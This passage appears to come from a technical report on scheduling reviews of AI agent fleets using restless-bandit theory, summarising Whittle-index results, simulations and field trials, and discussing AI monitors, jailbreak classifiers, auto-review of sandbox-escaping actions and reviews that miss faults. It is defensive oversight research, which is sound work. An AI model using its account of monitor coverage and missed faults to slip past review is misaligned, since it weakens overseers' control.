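For example, suppose the person is available half the time, and two tasks with delay costs of 4 and 1 have nothing left to do except wait for answers. The task with the lower delay cost waits two extra periods on average, so $\Delta_{ij}$ is 2. The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the single-task costs and the pair costs. It then chooses the actions that minimise the present period's cost plus this estimate.

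In 864 cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. For a version without the pair costs, which ignores competition for the person, the gap was 1.24% on average and 21% in the worst case.

Wang and colleagues also prove that their policy's cost is at most twice the optimum once no search can succeed and the person must answer every remaining question. They have no such general guarantee while searches are still worthwhile. Considering questions only in pairs can also hide a shortage of the person's time. Suppose 12 identical tasks each have nine periods of other work to do, and only delay adds to the cost. Any two questions can wait without delaying a task, but all 12 can't. A version of the policy that postpones questions when its estimates are tied has a cost of 163, while the optimum is 114. Answering a question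 whenever there is a tie avoids the problem.

The model differs from periodic review because its agents ask for help, its tasks end, and an answer settles a question for good, whereas a reviewed agent can go wrong again. The counterexample therefore doesn't apply to the hidden-fault model, but the cause of the reversal also applies to reviews, which is that using a slot for one agent delays the agents queuing behind it.

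In the same study, the advantage of accounting for this competition grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, because the extra tasks all had to share one person. Whittle instead considered the case where capacity grows in proportion to the number of projects.

### Whittle's conjecture

Whittle conjectured that the index rule is asymptotically optimal for every indexable model, meaning that its gap per project shrinks to zero as the number of projects and the budget grow in fixed proportion. Two years later, Weber and Weiss showed that this is false in general but true under an additional condition, as *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* recounts. Zhang and Frazier (2021), in *Restless Bandits with Many Arms*, note that in some indexable problems the total gap grows in proportion to the number of projects, so the gap per project does not shrink to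 zero. Weber and Weiss thought that such cases were rare and the losses very small.

The additional condition, called the global attractor condition, concerns the mix of states in the fleet, meaning the fraction of agents in each state. In a large fleet of identical agents, random differences between agents mostly cancel out, so today's mix almost determines tomorrow's under the index rule. The relaxed solution has an ideal mix, which stays the same from day to day and gives the lowest average loss. The condition requires the index rule to bring the fleet to this mix from every possible starting mix. If the condition fails, the fleet may cycle forever or settle into a worse mix. Adding more agents and reviewers wouldn't help, because the problem doesn't come from randomness.

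*Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which projects move around a ring of eight states. In four of the states, a project should receive work to move forward, and in the other four it should be left alone. There is capacity to work on half the projects, which is exactly enough when half of them are in each group of states. If most of them are in the four states where they need work, many go without. In another example, taken from earlier work, the gap between the Whittle rule and the best schedule doesn't shrink as the number of projects grows.

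There is no simple test for a global attractor, and researchers mostly rely on simulation. For a fleet of agents, it makes sense to start the simulation from several mixes, including one where every agent is newly launched, since many fleets begin that way.

### How the gap can shrink so fast

Where the global attractor condition and a further technical condition hold, the gap per project under Whittle's rule is at most a constant times $e^{-CN}$, for some positive $C$ that doesn't depend on $N$. Hong and colleagues credit this result to Nicolas Gast, Bruno Gaujal and Chen Yan. The bound is surprising because the fraction of projects in each state fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and one might expect the gap to be at least that large.

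The gap can be smaller because busy and quiet days can cancel out. In the earlier fleet of 100 agents, only some of the agents at the cut-off received reviews, so one fewer review would cost \$52.30 and one more would save the same amount. Small swings around the budget therefore make no difference on average.

The fleet of 1,000 agents had no such group at the cut-off. Losing a review would add more to the loss than gaining one would reduce it, so equal swings in both directions would leave a net loss. Researchers call a model like this degenerate. Its gap typically shrinks more slowly if demand for reviews fluctuates at random, but demand in this fleet doesn't fluctuate.

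### Schedules that steer the fleet

Newer policies avoid the need for the global attractor condition by steering the fleet towards the ideal mix. Follow-the-Virtual-Advice, a 2023 method by Hong and colleagues, gives each project a simulated twin that follows the relaxed solution and never has to compete for capacity. In each period, the scheduler checks which twins would receive work and gives work to the corresponding real projects, as far as the budget allows. The twins change state independently, so in a large collection the number due to receive work stays close to the budget, whatever states the real projects are in. The scheduler can therefore treat most projects the same way as their twins. Once a project reaches the same state as its twin, their states continue to match until the budget forces the scheduler to treat them differently.

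This method has a gap per project of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. It mainly requires that a project copying its twin's actions eventually reach the same state as the twin. Hidden-fault agents meet this requirement easily, because the first review an agent and its twin share sets both back to day one. But the twins add randomness. For the fleet of 1,000 agents, simulating the twins independently would produce an average of 100 reviews a day, with a standard deviation of about nine, and the resulting schedule would have a small gap, while the index rule has none.

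*Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) divides the projects into groups instead. The first group already has nearly the ideal mix of states, and the scheduler uses a priority order to choose which of its projects to work on. In the second group, the scheduler works on the proportion of projects in each state that the relaxed solution prescribes, which gradually brings the group towards the ideal mix. It uses the rest of the budget on the remaining projects. Over time, all the projects move into the first group.

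The two-group policy has an exponentially small gap under three conditions, which a modeller can check from the linear programme for a single project:

- A project that follows the relaxed solution must settle into one long-run pattern, without repeating a cycle of fixed length.
- Exactly one state must be at the cut-off, with some of its projects receiving work and others not.
- Small departures from the ideal mix must die out.

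For a large class of models that break the last condition, Hong and colleagues prove that no policy can come closer to the relaxation bound than order $1/\sqrt{N}$. The fleet of 1,000 agents breaks the first two conditions, because agents reviewed exactly every 12 days repeat the same cycle forever and none are at the cut-off. Its index schedule still reaches the bound. A model that fails such conditions loses the guarantee but may still have a good schedule.

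In September 2026, Hong and colleagues extended the two-group approach to several budgets. For instance, an organisation might limit both reviewers' hours and computing time, and a thorough review might use more of each than a quick one. A single ranking can't balance the two budgets, because a review that uses few hours may use a lot of computing time. The new policy instead solves a set of linear equations in each period to find how many projects in each state should receive each kind of action. The answers are rarely whole numbers, and rounding them leaves a gap of order $1/N$. Earlier results for long-run averages with several budgets had reached only $1/\sqrt{N}$.

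All these guarantees are for identical projects, apart from extensions. If every agent has its own model, there may be no common set of states whose mix the scheduler could steer. The September paper cites an earlier policy that still achieves order $1/\sqrt{N}$ in this case. Narasimha and Gast (2025), in *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, study another approach, which makes a short plan and revises it in every period:

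1. Record the present state of every project.
2. Solve a linear programme for the next few periods, with a value attached to the state in which each project ends the plan. The budget has to hold in every period, but only on average over the possible outcomes.
3. Carry out the first period's decisions, using random rounding to turn fractions into whole projects.
4. Discard the rest of the plan and start again from the new states.

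This kind of plan can allow for a foreseeable shortage, such as the one caused by the 50 risky migrations due on Friday in the earlier example. A one-period plan reduces to a priority index. In the paper's simulations, plans of five periods were long enough. Planning takes more computation than the index rule, because the scheduler has to solve a linear programme for the whole fleet in every period, whereas the index rule only looks up numbers and sorts them.

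The abstract gives the gap as order $1/\sqrt{N}$, but that rate depends on a conjecture that the necessary length of the plan doesn't grow with the number of projects. Without the conjecture, Narasimha and Gast divide time into segments and plan to the end of each one. Segments of length proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ give an error of about

$$\varepsilon+\frac{K}{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}$$

for some constant $K$. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $N^{-1/4}$, and so is the resulting gap.

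Their theorem also requires that a project left alone for long enough have some chance of being in the same state as an identical one that received any other sequence of actions. Agents with visible faults can satisfy this, because an agent that has just been repaired may be faulty again by the next day. The hidden-fault model doesn't satisfy it if its state is the number of days since the last review, because an agent left alone for a month can't have the same count as one reviewed yesterday.

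| Rule | Projects | Order of the gap per project | Growth in fleet and budget that halves the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle's rule, with a global attractor | identical | $e^{-CN}$ | a fixed number of extra projects |
| Simulated twins | identical | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | four times |
| Two groups | identical | $e^{-CN}$ | a fixed number of extra projects |
| Linear equations, several budgets | identical | $1/N$ | two times |
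| Revised plans, if short ones suffice | all different | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | four times |
| Revised plans, without that assumption | all different | $N^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |

These orders describe how fast the guarantees improve as the number of agents $N$ grows, so a guarantee with a faster order can still be weaker for a given fleet. If $C$ is 0.001, for example, $e^{-CN}$ is 0.37 with 1,000 agents, while $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.03. The total gap can also grow while the gap per agent shrinks. At order $1/\sqrt{N}$, a fleet four times as large has half the gap per agent and twice the total gap.

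### When the fleet won't run for long

Theorems about long-run averages do not cover what happens before the fleet reaches a steady state. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* shows how much this can matter, using a telephone health programme with two kinds of patient. A "greedy" patient who gets a call stays engaged for one period, which is worth 1, and then drops out even if called again. A "reliable" patient stays engaged for as long as the calls continue, and each engaged period is worth 0.99. Any patient who misses a call drops out for good. Half the patients are of each kind, and the health workers can call half of all patients each period.

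Whittle's rule calls the greedy patients first, because a call to one of them gains a reward of 1 instead of 0.99. The reliable patients drop out in the meantime, and soon there is nobody left to call. Calling the reliable patients throughout would earn at least $0.99/(1-\beta)$ times as much, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. With $\beta=0.95$, that is about 20 times, however many patients there are.

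The index leaves this out because it is calculated as if the time for a call always had the same value elsewhere. When that value equals a reliable patient's index, later calls to that patient do only as much good as using the time elsewhere, so the chance to make them adds nothing to the index. Under the real budget, those later calls would take nothing away from other patients, because the health workers would have no other use for their time.

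The paper also modifies the example so that patients who drop out can return and every state can eventually lead to every other. This addresses the possible objection that patients who leave forever are an extreme case the theorems already exclude. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the three probabilities that control these extra transitions set to 1%, Whittle's rule earned 3.04, while the optimum is at least 9.32. The modified model is indexable. The paper didn't formally test for a global attractor, but its simulations always settled at the same mix of states.

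The rule does badly here because the system settles too slowly. A discount factor of 0.95 puts most of the weight on roughly the next 20 periods, but a patient who drops out takes 50 periods on average to return. In the same paper, the rule's reward moved closer to the optimum when the planning horizon was longer or the system settled faster. With the three probabilities at 5%, 10% and 10%, the rule earned 7.33, and the optimum was at least 8.65.

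Agents with hidden faults are less vulnerable to this problem, since a review restores them however long they have waited. The fleet of 1,000 agents took about 20 days to recover from a bad start, which would hardly matter over a year but could matter a lot in a three-week project. The problem in the health example could also affect organisations whose agents can do lasting damage, such as by driving away customers who rarely come back.

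For a short-lived fleet, the price of a review should change over time. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* explains that the value of working on a project depends on the current mix of project states, so the best priority order changes as the mix does. Its policies use a separate price for each period up to a cut-off date. With discounted rewards and $N$ identical projects, their reward per project falls short of the best possible by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and they require neither indexability nor a global attractor.

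Zhang and Frazier prove that, when the end date is fixed, a broad class of priority policies has a gap per project of order $1/N$, or $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the model is degenerate. In the non-degenerate case, the total gap stays below a fixed limit however large the fleet becomes. These results don't carry over to a fleet that runs indefinitely, because the guarantees can weaken quickly as the end date gets later.

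Fu, Moran and Niño-Mora (2026), in *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits*, also assume a fixed end date but allow several groups of projects that differ from one another. For a wide class of policies, they prove that the chance of straying from the predicted path by more than a given amount falls exponentially as the fleet grows, even in degenerate models. The average gap need not be exponentially small, however. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has almost no chance of being five or more percentage points from 50%, but it is typically off by about half a point.

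### How to read a gap

The relaxation bound is often more useful than a convergence rate, because many of the theorems have conditions that a real fleet may break. A schedule's loss can exceed the optimal loss by at most the difference between the schedule's loss and the bound. An organisation can therefore certify how far a simulated schedule can be from optimal without knowing the optimal schedule or checking for a global attractor. The simulation only has to run long enough that random error is small compared with that difference.

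A large difference doesn't prove that the schedule is bad, because the bound may be impossible to reach. Suppose one reviewer can review one of three agents each day, and each agent has a 1% daily chance of developing a hidden fault. A fault costs \$6,000 a day in the first agent, \$2,500 in the second and \$550 in the third. The relaxed solution reviews them every two, three and six days respectively, for an average loss of \$68.48 a day. As the pinwheel example showed, one reviewer can't keep to all three cycles.

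The index rule reviews the first agent every two days, the third every six days, and the second at alternating intervals of two and four days. The loss is \$72.57 a day, 6.0% above the bound, but no schedule can do better. Reviewing the first agent every other day limits the second to intervals of an even number of days, and breaking that pattern costs more than it saves. With six copies of each agent and six reviewers, however, the cycles fit together, and the index schedule's 6% excess over the bound is avoidable.

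The percentage shortfall also depends on whether it is measured in reward or in loss. Suppose a sound agent earns one unit a day, a faulty one earns nothing, and the best schedule keeps agents sound 99% of the time. A schedule that earns 0.4% less keeps them sound about 98.6% of the time, so the time lost to faults rises from 1% to about 1.4%, an increase of about 40%. Many papers on restless bandits report rewards, and an organisation that cares about faults should convert their figures to losses before comparing them with its own.

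Unavoidable costs can make a mistake look smaller in the same way. In the example with tasks A, B and C, the total cost is 3.9% higher when the person answers A first instead of B. But both totals include 5.5 from the first period, when all three tasks are unfinished whatever the person does. Without that 5.5, the increase is about 16%.

A gap measures the distance from the best schedule within the model, so it can't show that the model is wrong. For example, the schedule for 1,000 agents stayed optimal as the routine agents got worse, even though its losses rose sharply. The gap also wouldn't reflect a flaw that affects many agents at once, because the model treats their faults as independent.

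A policy that is nearly optimal in the model can do worse than a cruder one if the inputs are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this on 144 cases with four tasks. With correct inputs, their pairwise policy was 0.10% worse than the optimum on average. When they underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, the average gap rose to 0.74% and the worst to 10.3%. With the same error, the cruder version, which ignored competition between tasks, had an average gap of 0.53% and a worst of 5.8%.

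## What simulations and field trials have found

The theorems describe how the gap behaves as a fleet grows. An organisation also needs to know how large the gap is likely to be for its own fleet, and whether a simpler rule would do nearly as well. Researchers have studied both questions in simulations, and some have tried index schedules in the field.

### Robots that stop and wait for help

Dahiya and colleagues simulated a fleet of delivery robots, which is close in structure to a fleet of supervised agents. Each robot crosses a city through seven waypoints and may get stuck. An operator can drive a stuck robot to the next waypoint in some zones, but can only reset it in place in others. There is a penalty for each period before a robot arrives and a further penalty for using an operator.

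The optimal policy can still be computed for up to four robots and two operators. Dahiya and colleagues generated 100 such problems with random failure rates and simulated each one a million times. In most of them, the index rule came within 5% of the optimum. It did worse as the number of robots per operator rose, and that number never exceeded four. The earlier fleet of 1,000 agents had ten agents for each daily review. The theorems suggest that a larger fleet would offset some of the difference, but this experiment was too small to test this.

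The optimum was too hard to compute for fleets of up to 25 robots, so the study compared the index rule with simpler rules. The index rule had the lowest average cost per robot. The runner-up ranks robots by the cost that immediate help would save if all later help were free, so it ignores the competition for operators. Next came rules that look one or two steps ahead and assume no help afterwards. Their computing time grew exponentially, and they couldn't finish the larger problems within the ten seconds allowed per run. The worst rule sent operators only to robots that were already stuck and chose at random when there were too many, which is much like an organisation waiting for its agents to ask for help.

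The time needed to compute the index schedule grew in proportion to the number of robots and didn't depend on the number of operators.

The same study tested how often such models are indexable. Of 1,000 random robot models, 999 were indexable with a discount factor of 0.9, 992 with 0.95 and 940 with 0.99. Dahiya and colleagues derived a quick check that guarantees indexability for any model that passes it, but only 700, 607 and 452 of the models passed. Failing the check is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't indexable, and a full numerical test is worth running. The decline in indexability towards 0.99 matters for a fleet that runs indefinitely, because its discount factor should be close to 1. The researchers used only models that pass the check in their cost comparisons, so those results don't cover models that fail it.

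The scheduler in these simulations could see every robot's condition, knew all the probabilities and could rely on the robots failing independently.

### Patients whose lapses nobody sees

The closest evidence on faults that nobody can see comes from Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's treatment model, in which contacting a patient who may have lapsed restores them. They simulated 1,560 cases with 100 to 1,000 patients and enough staff to contact 5%, 10% or 20% of them per period. The first two sets of cases mix two or three fixed types of patient. In the third set, each patient has slightly different probabilities.

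The table gives the average shortfall in reward from the relaxation bound. The last column gives the largest shortfall in any case.

| Rule | Two types | Three types | Varied patients | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | 0.40% | 0.43% | 0.39% | 1.34% |
| Lagrangian index, every slot filled | 0.39% | 0.40% | 0.36% | 1.34% |
| Lagrangian index, positive values only | 1.95% | 1.75% | 1.28% | 8.67% |
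| Round-robin | 3.59% | 5.23% | 4.94% | 13.94% |
| Highest-risk-first | 10.10% | 12.24% | 9.05% | 44.33% |
| No contacts | 61.64% | 63.80% | 58.52% | 86.03% |

The true gaps may be smaller. Nearly 0.1 percentage points of each figure comes simply from stopping the simulations after 700 periods.

Round-robin, which contacts everyone in turn and needs no model, did better on average than highest-risk-first in all three sets. It also achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over making no contacts. An organisation that can't estimate its agents' fault rates could reasonably start with round-robin.

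The ten cases in which highest-risk-first did worst relative to Whittle's rule all had the same mix of patients. Half lapsed with probability 5% per period and half with probability 35%, everyone recovered unaided with probability 1%, and staff could contact one patient in ten. Highest-risk-first fell 33% short of the bound, round-robin 1.3% and Whittle's rule 0.2%.

The belief formula from earlier explains the difference. Five periods after a contact, a lapse-prone patient has an 87% chance of having lapsed, while a steadier patient's chance never rises above 83%, however long they go without contact. Contacting every lapse-prone patient once every five periods uses the whole budget, so highest-risk-first eventually stops contacting the steadier half. Those patients then follow their treatment only one-sixth of the time, although a single contact would keep them on it for 20 periods on average.

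Highest-risk-first does much better when the steadier patients also matter more. In the first set, Whittle's rule earned only 2% more than highest-risk-first when the steadier type carried twice the reward, compared with 15% or 16% more under the other weightings. In the fleet of 1,000 agents, the high-stakes agents were also the reliable ones, which helps explain why highest-risk-first came out slightly ahead of equal rotation there.

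Averaged over each set, Whittle's rule earned 10% to 15% more than highest-risk-first. The advantage was 13% to 21% at the tightest capacity, when staff could contact 5% of patients per period, and about 5% or 6% when they could contact 20%.

Niño-Mora and Pellitero García made up the probabilities, and in the first two sets they chose patients who rarely recover without help, because that is when the choice of whom to contact matters most. They also gave the scheduler each patient's exact probabilities. The simulations don't test how well the rule works when a monitor flags many agents on the same day.

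The patients also lapse far more often than most organisations would tolerate in their agents. With the mix just described, round-robin leaves patients off treatment about 45% of the time in the long run. A small percentage shortfall in reward is therefore also a small percentage increase in loss, whereas for very reliable agents it could be a large one.

### Machines that staff replace without inspection

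Akbarzadeh and Mahajan studied machines that wear out through several stages until a service visit replaces them. The staff learn the new machine's condition when they install it in one version of the model, but not in the other.

In their simulations, Whittle's rule was close to optimal for small systems and did better than the myopic rule for large ones. The saving of up to 14.6% mentioned earlier comes from their work on these machines. The results are most relevant to redeployed agents that deteriorate gradually, for instance as errors build up in their memory.

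### A microscope that can look at one place at a time

More recently, *Restless Multi-Process Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications to Self-Driving Microscopies* (Anguera Peris, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the index to monitoring, using it to choose where an automated microscope should look. The microscope can image only one well of cells at a time, while cells in the other wells keep changing. The aim is to catch as many cells as possible in one phase of their growth.

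The first test simulated 30 wells, each containing 100 independent processes, and measured regret, the shortfall compared with always choosing the most active well. After 4,000 choices, the index rule's regret was 37% lower than that of Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a random estimate for each well from a probability distribution and picks the well with the best estimate. When all the wells had the same transition rates, the index rule's average advantage over the other methods fell to 13%. The index rule performed worst when the cells changed so quickly that the last image revealed little about their current state.

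The second test replayed recorded images of real cells, so the index didn't control the microscope. The researchers had photographed all 96 wells every hour for 29 hours. They estimated the transition rates from the first three hours, then let each rule choose one well at a time from the remaining hours. They also made ten slightly different data points from each hour's images, so many of the 240 choices involved nearly the same information.

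In this replay, the index rule's regret was 93% lower than round-robin's. The paper's abstract describes the result as capturing 93% more events in live imaging, which is a different and much stronger claim. Suppose the ideal chooser would see 1,000 active cells and round-robin would see 800, a regret of 200. With 93% less regret, the index rule would see 986, which is 23% more than round-robin.

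The microscope's task is like finding as many faulty agents as possible, which, as the worked schedule showed, differs from reducing the loss they cause. The replay method doesn't carry over to reviews either. It works for the microscope because Anguera Peris and colleagues could assume that photographing the cells didn't affect them. A review changes the agent, so an organisation can't learn from its logs how an unreviewed agent would have behaved after a review.

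### Calls to mothers in India

In the simulations, the same model produces both the index and the outcomes, so the model is right by construction. In a field trial, the model may be wrong because the estimated rates are out of date, staff fail to reach people, or people respond in ways it leaves out. If the schedule still does better than the alternative, the model was good enough for that purpose. But a field trial can't measure the optimality gap, because nobody knows what the best schedule would have achieved.

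The main field evidence comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care. Many mothers gradually stop listening. Health workers can phone some of them to encourage them to continue, but there are too few workers to phone everyone. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups of almost equal size:

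- One group received the usual service, in which mothers could request a call but staff did not initiate any.
- In the second, staff also phoned about 225 mothers a week in order of enrolment.
- In the third, they phoned the same number, chosen by Whittle index.

The model has two states, engaged and not engaged. A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The researchers estimated the transition rates from 4,238 earlier participants, whom they sorted into 40 clusters. The staff who made the calls didn't know which trial group a mother was in.

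Over seven weeks, the group without extra calls had 1,944 engagement drops, counting a mother once for each week she was disengaged. Calls in order of enrolment prevented 101 of these drops, or 5.2%. Calls chosen by index prevented 622, or 32.0%. The index prevented about four drops for every ten calls, compared with fewer than one for the enrolment order.

The evidence that the index calls helped at all is fairly good. If they had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time ($p=0.044$). The comparison with enrolment order is the better test of the ranking, because both groups received the same number of calls. The index group had 28.3% fewer drops in that comparison, but the result misses the usual 5% standard ($p=0.098$). Mate and colleagues call it significant at the 10% level.

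Even if the difference is real, part of it might come from simply phoning mothers who had stopped listening. In the first week, every index call went to such a mother, compared with 64% of the calls made in enrolment order. The trial had no group in which staff phoned disengaged mothers at random. Among the disengaged mothers phoned that week, 31.2% of those chosen by index were listening again by week seven, compared with 13.7% of those phoned in enrolment order. This suggests that the index also helped staff choose well among disengaged mothers, although some of them might have returned without a call.

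Mate and colleagues compared the index with a myopic rule only in simulation. They deliberately chose a difficult mix of mothers, some who return without prompting and others who may leave for good. The myopic rule did worse than choosing at random, while the index did well throughout.

ARMMAN went on to use the system every week, and by 2024 it had served 350,000 mothers. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger randomised trial that tested whether better listening also changed what mothers knew and did. The trial began with 34,453 registered mothers, and the index selected 4,495 of them for a call. The researchers also computed indices for the control group and compared the selected mothers with the control mothers whom the index would have selected. This makes the effect easier to detect, since most mothers in either group would never have received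 a call.

Listening rose by 3.6% among the mothers selected for calls and fell by 8.5% among their counterparts. The survey results are weaker. The researchers asked 23 questions and highlighted three, using data from the first two of the three groups they enrolled. After delivery, 30.6% of the called mothers were taking calcium pills, compared with 24.4% of the others ($p=0.041$). For iron pills, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% ($p=0.098$). Answers to the third question, about the baby's birth weight, also differed ($p=0.008$). With 23 questions, about one result would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, and the third group of mothers showed no significant effect.

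The survey comparison may also overstate the benefit of the calls. It included selected mothers only if they had answered the health worker's call, and about a quarter had not. The control mothers had no such call to answer, so they may have been harder to reach and less interested on average. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the two groups by Whittle index, which may not remove that difference.

The control group in this second trial received no extra calls, so the trial measures the combined effect of calls and targeting. It can't show whether targeting by the index worked better than another rule would have. In simulations of the same programme with 1,000 calls a week, *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* found that a policy based on linear programming averaged a reward about 200 higher than Whittle's rule. The index can therefore do better than calling in order of enrolment without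 being the best available method.

The most relevant finding for AI agents is that a schedule built from rough, pooled estimates worked on people who were not in the original data. In the programme, unlike in agent review, the scheduler can see everyone's state without using up any calls, because the phone system records every week whether each mother listened. The field trials therefore support the index for visible states, while the evidence for hidden faults comes only from simulations.

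### What nobody has tested

None of these studies includes AI agents. The robot and treatment simulations gave the scheduler the true probabilities, and Mate and colleagues could estimate theirs from data on thousands of earlier participants. A company with 40 agents and a few months of review records has much less data. The simulations also assume independent changes, which is more plausible for patients in different households than for agents that share a model.

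A trial on agents would also be harder to run than the one in India. To measure hidden faults, the organisation would have to examine a random sample of agents under each schedule, including agents that the schedule does not select for review. In the worked example, the average loss was about 7% higher under equal rotation than under the index schedule. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the trial would need roughly 24,000 independent random checks under each schedule. At 100 checks a day, the checks for both schedules would take up the fleet's entire review capacity for more than a year.

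## Fitting the schedule to real reviewers and a changing fleet

The worked schedule assumed one kind of review, reviewers who find every fault and never tire, and a fleet that stays the same. An organisation can relax each assumption, sometimes just by changing a number in the formula, but sometimes it needs a new model and a numerical calculation.

### Cheap checks and expensive reviews

Many organisations can now have either an automated reviewer or a person check an agent's work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in Codex in which a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that would take the coding agent outside its sandbox, an isolated area that limits the harm the agent can do. With this setting, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

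Automated screening also now adds little to computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its first classifiers against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training, raised computing costs by 23.7%, while their successors add about 1%. In the newer system, a simple probe of the model's internal activations screens every exchange, and a more expensive classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags. These figures don't show how many faults two-stage screening would find in agents' work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a system that does check agents' actions, but it gives no percentage and says only that the checks may have a small impact on token use, cost and delay.

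If the scheduler can give each agent a quick check, a human review or neither, it has three actions per agent instead of two, and the problem becomes a multi-action bandit. Whittle's index extends to this problem if one budget, such as a fixed number of reviewer hours, covers all the actions. An agent's index for its second hour is the hourly price at which adding that hour to the first is only just worthwhile. *Q-Learning Lagrange Policies for Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2021) describes the resulting rule, under which the scheduler assigns hours one at a time, each to the agent with the highest index for its next hour.

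The rule relies on diminishing returns. Suppose the first hour on agent A saves $50 and the second saves $20. The first hour on agent B saves only $10 but the second saves $90, because nobody can make sense of B's work in less than two hours. With two hours available, the rule assigns both to A and saves $70, although assigning both to B would save $100.

Automated checks use computing time rather than reviewer hours, so they need their own budget and their own charge per check. The one-agent problem then includes both charges, and the agents can still be treated separately. But the index for each kind of review has to take the other kind into account. Biswas, Killian and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness for Workers Who Pull the Arms*, show why with an example about poaching. One ranger can clear overgrown brush, and another can find snares, but only once the brush is gone. Clearing brush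 never makes an area safe by itself, so its index is zero when calculated separately, and the first ranger is never sent. Biswas and colleagues correct this by assuming, when they calculate one worker's index, that the other workers will also be available later at a charge. The index for an automated check that only raises flags needs the same correction, because such a check is worthless unless a person may follow it up.

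A small example shows when to escalate. Suppose that finding and fixing a fault today saves \$300, a human review costs \$60 and an automated check costs \$2. The check flags 82.4% of faulty agents and 13.9% of sound ones, the same rates as the monitor described earlier. If the belief that the agent is faulty is $x$, the expected net savings in dollars are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{human review:}\quad & 300x-60\\
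\text{check, then review if flagged:}\quad & 0.824x\,(300-60)-0.139(1-x)\,60-2\;=\;206.1x-10.34
\end{aligned}$$

and zero for leaving the agent alone.

| Belief that the agent is faulty | Best action |
|---|---|
| below 5% | leave it alone |
| 5% to 53% | run the check, and send flagged agents to a person |
| above 53% | send it straight to a person |

A quiet check would lower a belief of 53% only to about 19%. A human review pays for itself at 20%, so the check's result is hardly worth the $2 when the belief starts at 53%. A full model would calculate the $300 saving instead of assuming it, because it depends on how soon somebody would otherwise have found the fault.

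Checking an agent that is almost certainly sound costs $2 in computing and, on average, another $8.34 in reviewer time wasted on false alarms. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its code-review agent, which should report a problem only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of verifying it and the damage from a false alarm. The company accepted that the agent would find somewhat fewer bugs so that developers would trust its findings. A monitor of OpenAI's internal coding agents screened tens of millions of runs in five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read.

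Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend more monitoring for high-stakes deployments than for, say, an agent that summarises meeting notes. Fixed tiers like these are simple to run, but with thresholds on the belief, the same agent can move from no check to a check to a human review over time.

### Reviews that miss faults

Suppose a reviewer notices a fault with probability $d$. If the belief before the review is $x$ and the reviewer finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

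$$\frac{(1-d)\,x}{1-d\,x}.$$

With $d=0.8$ and $x=0.3$, this is 7.9%. If the agent has a 10% daily chance of a new fault, the belief rises to 17.1% by the next morning. If the reviewer had found and corrected a fault, the next morning's belief would be only 10%. A clean review therefore leaves more doubt than a repair, as long as repairs always work and the agent has at most one fault at a time.

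The closed-form index relied on the belief being $p$ on the morning after every review. With imperfect detection, the belief after a clean review depends on the belief before it. A clean review lowers a belief of 10% to 2.2%, but it lowers a belief of 60% only to 23.1%. The number of days since the last review is therefore no longer enough to determine the belief, which also depends on earlier intervals and findings.

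The index can still be computed numerically:

1. Choose about 1,000 evenly spaced beliefs between 0 and 1.
2. For each one, calculate the next day's belief without a review, after a clean review and after a repair.
3. If a result falls between two beliefs on the list, divide its probability between them, giving more to the nearer one.
4. Run the algorithm of Gast and colleagues on the resulting finite model, which also tests whether the model is indexable.
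5. Repeat with a finer list to check that the indices barely change.

Liu, Jia and Zhang (2023), in *PCL-Indexability and Whittle Index for Restless Bandits with General Observation Models*, use a similar approach for a wide class of unreliable observations. They approximate the problem with a finite one and apply the adaptive-greedy algorithm. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Restless Bandits with Imperfect Observations* (2021) allows errors in both directions, as when a reviewer misses some faults and reports others that aren't there.

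Theory offers less support when reviews are imperfect. In the model of imperfect feedback that Niño-Mora studies, a success shows that a radio channel is free, but a failure doesn't show whether it is free or busy. Several earlier proofs of indexability for such models required a discount factor of at most 1/2, which is far too low for a fleet reviewed daily. Niño-Mora's numerical tests found no violations of his conditions over a much wider range, but he could prove that they hold in only part of it. His index policy usually did better than the alternatives, but it sometimes fell well short of the relaxation bound, and in tests with two types of project the gap showed no sign of disappearing in large collections. These gaps may not carry over to reviews, because choosing a channel, unlike reviewing an agent, doesn't lead to repairs.

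Missed faults are expensive because they last at least until the next review. In the earlier fleet of 100 agents with 30 reviews a day, the loss was $1,141 a day with perfect reviews. If reviewers miss one fault in five and the intervals stay at three and four days, the loss rises 54% to $1,757 a day. A schedule that used the review findings might do slightly better.

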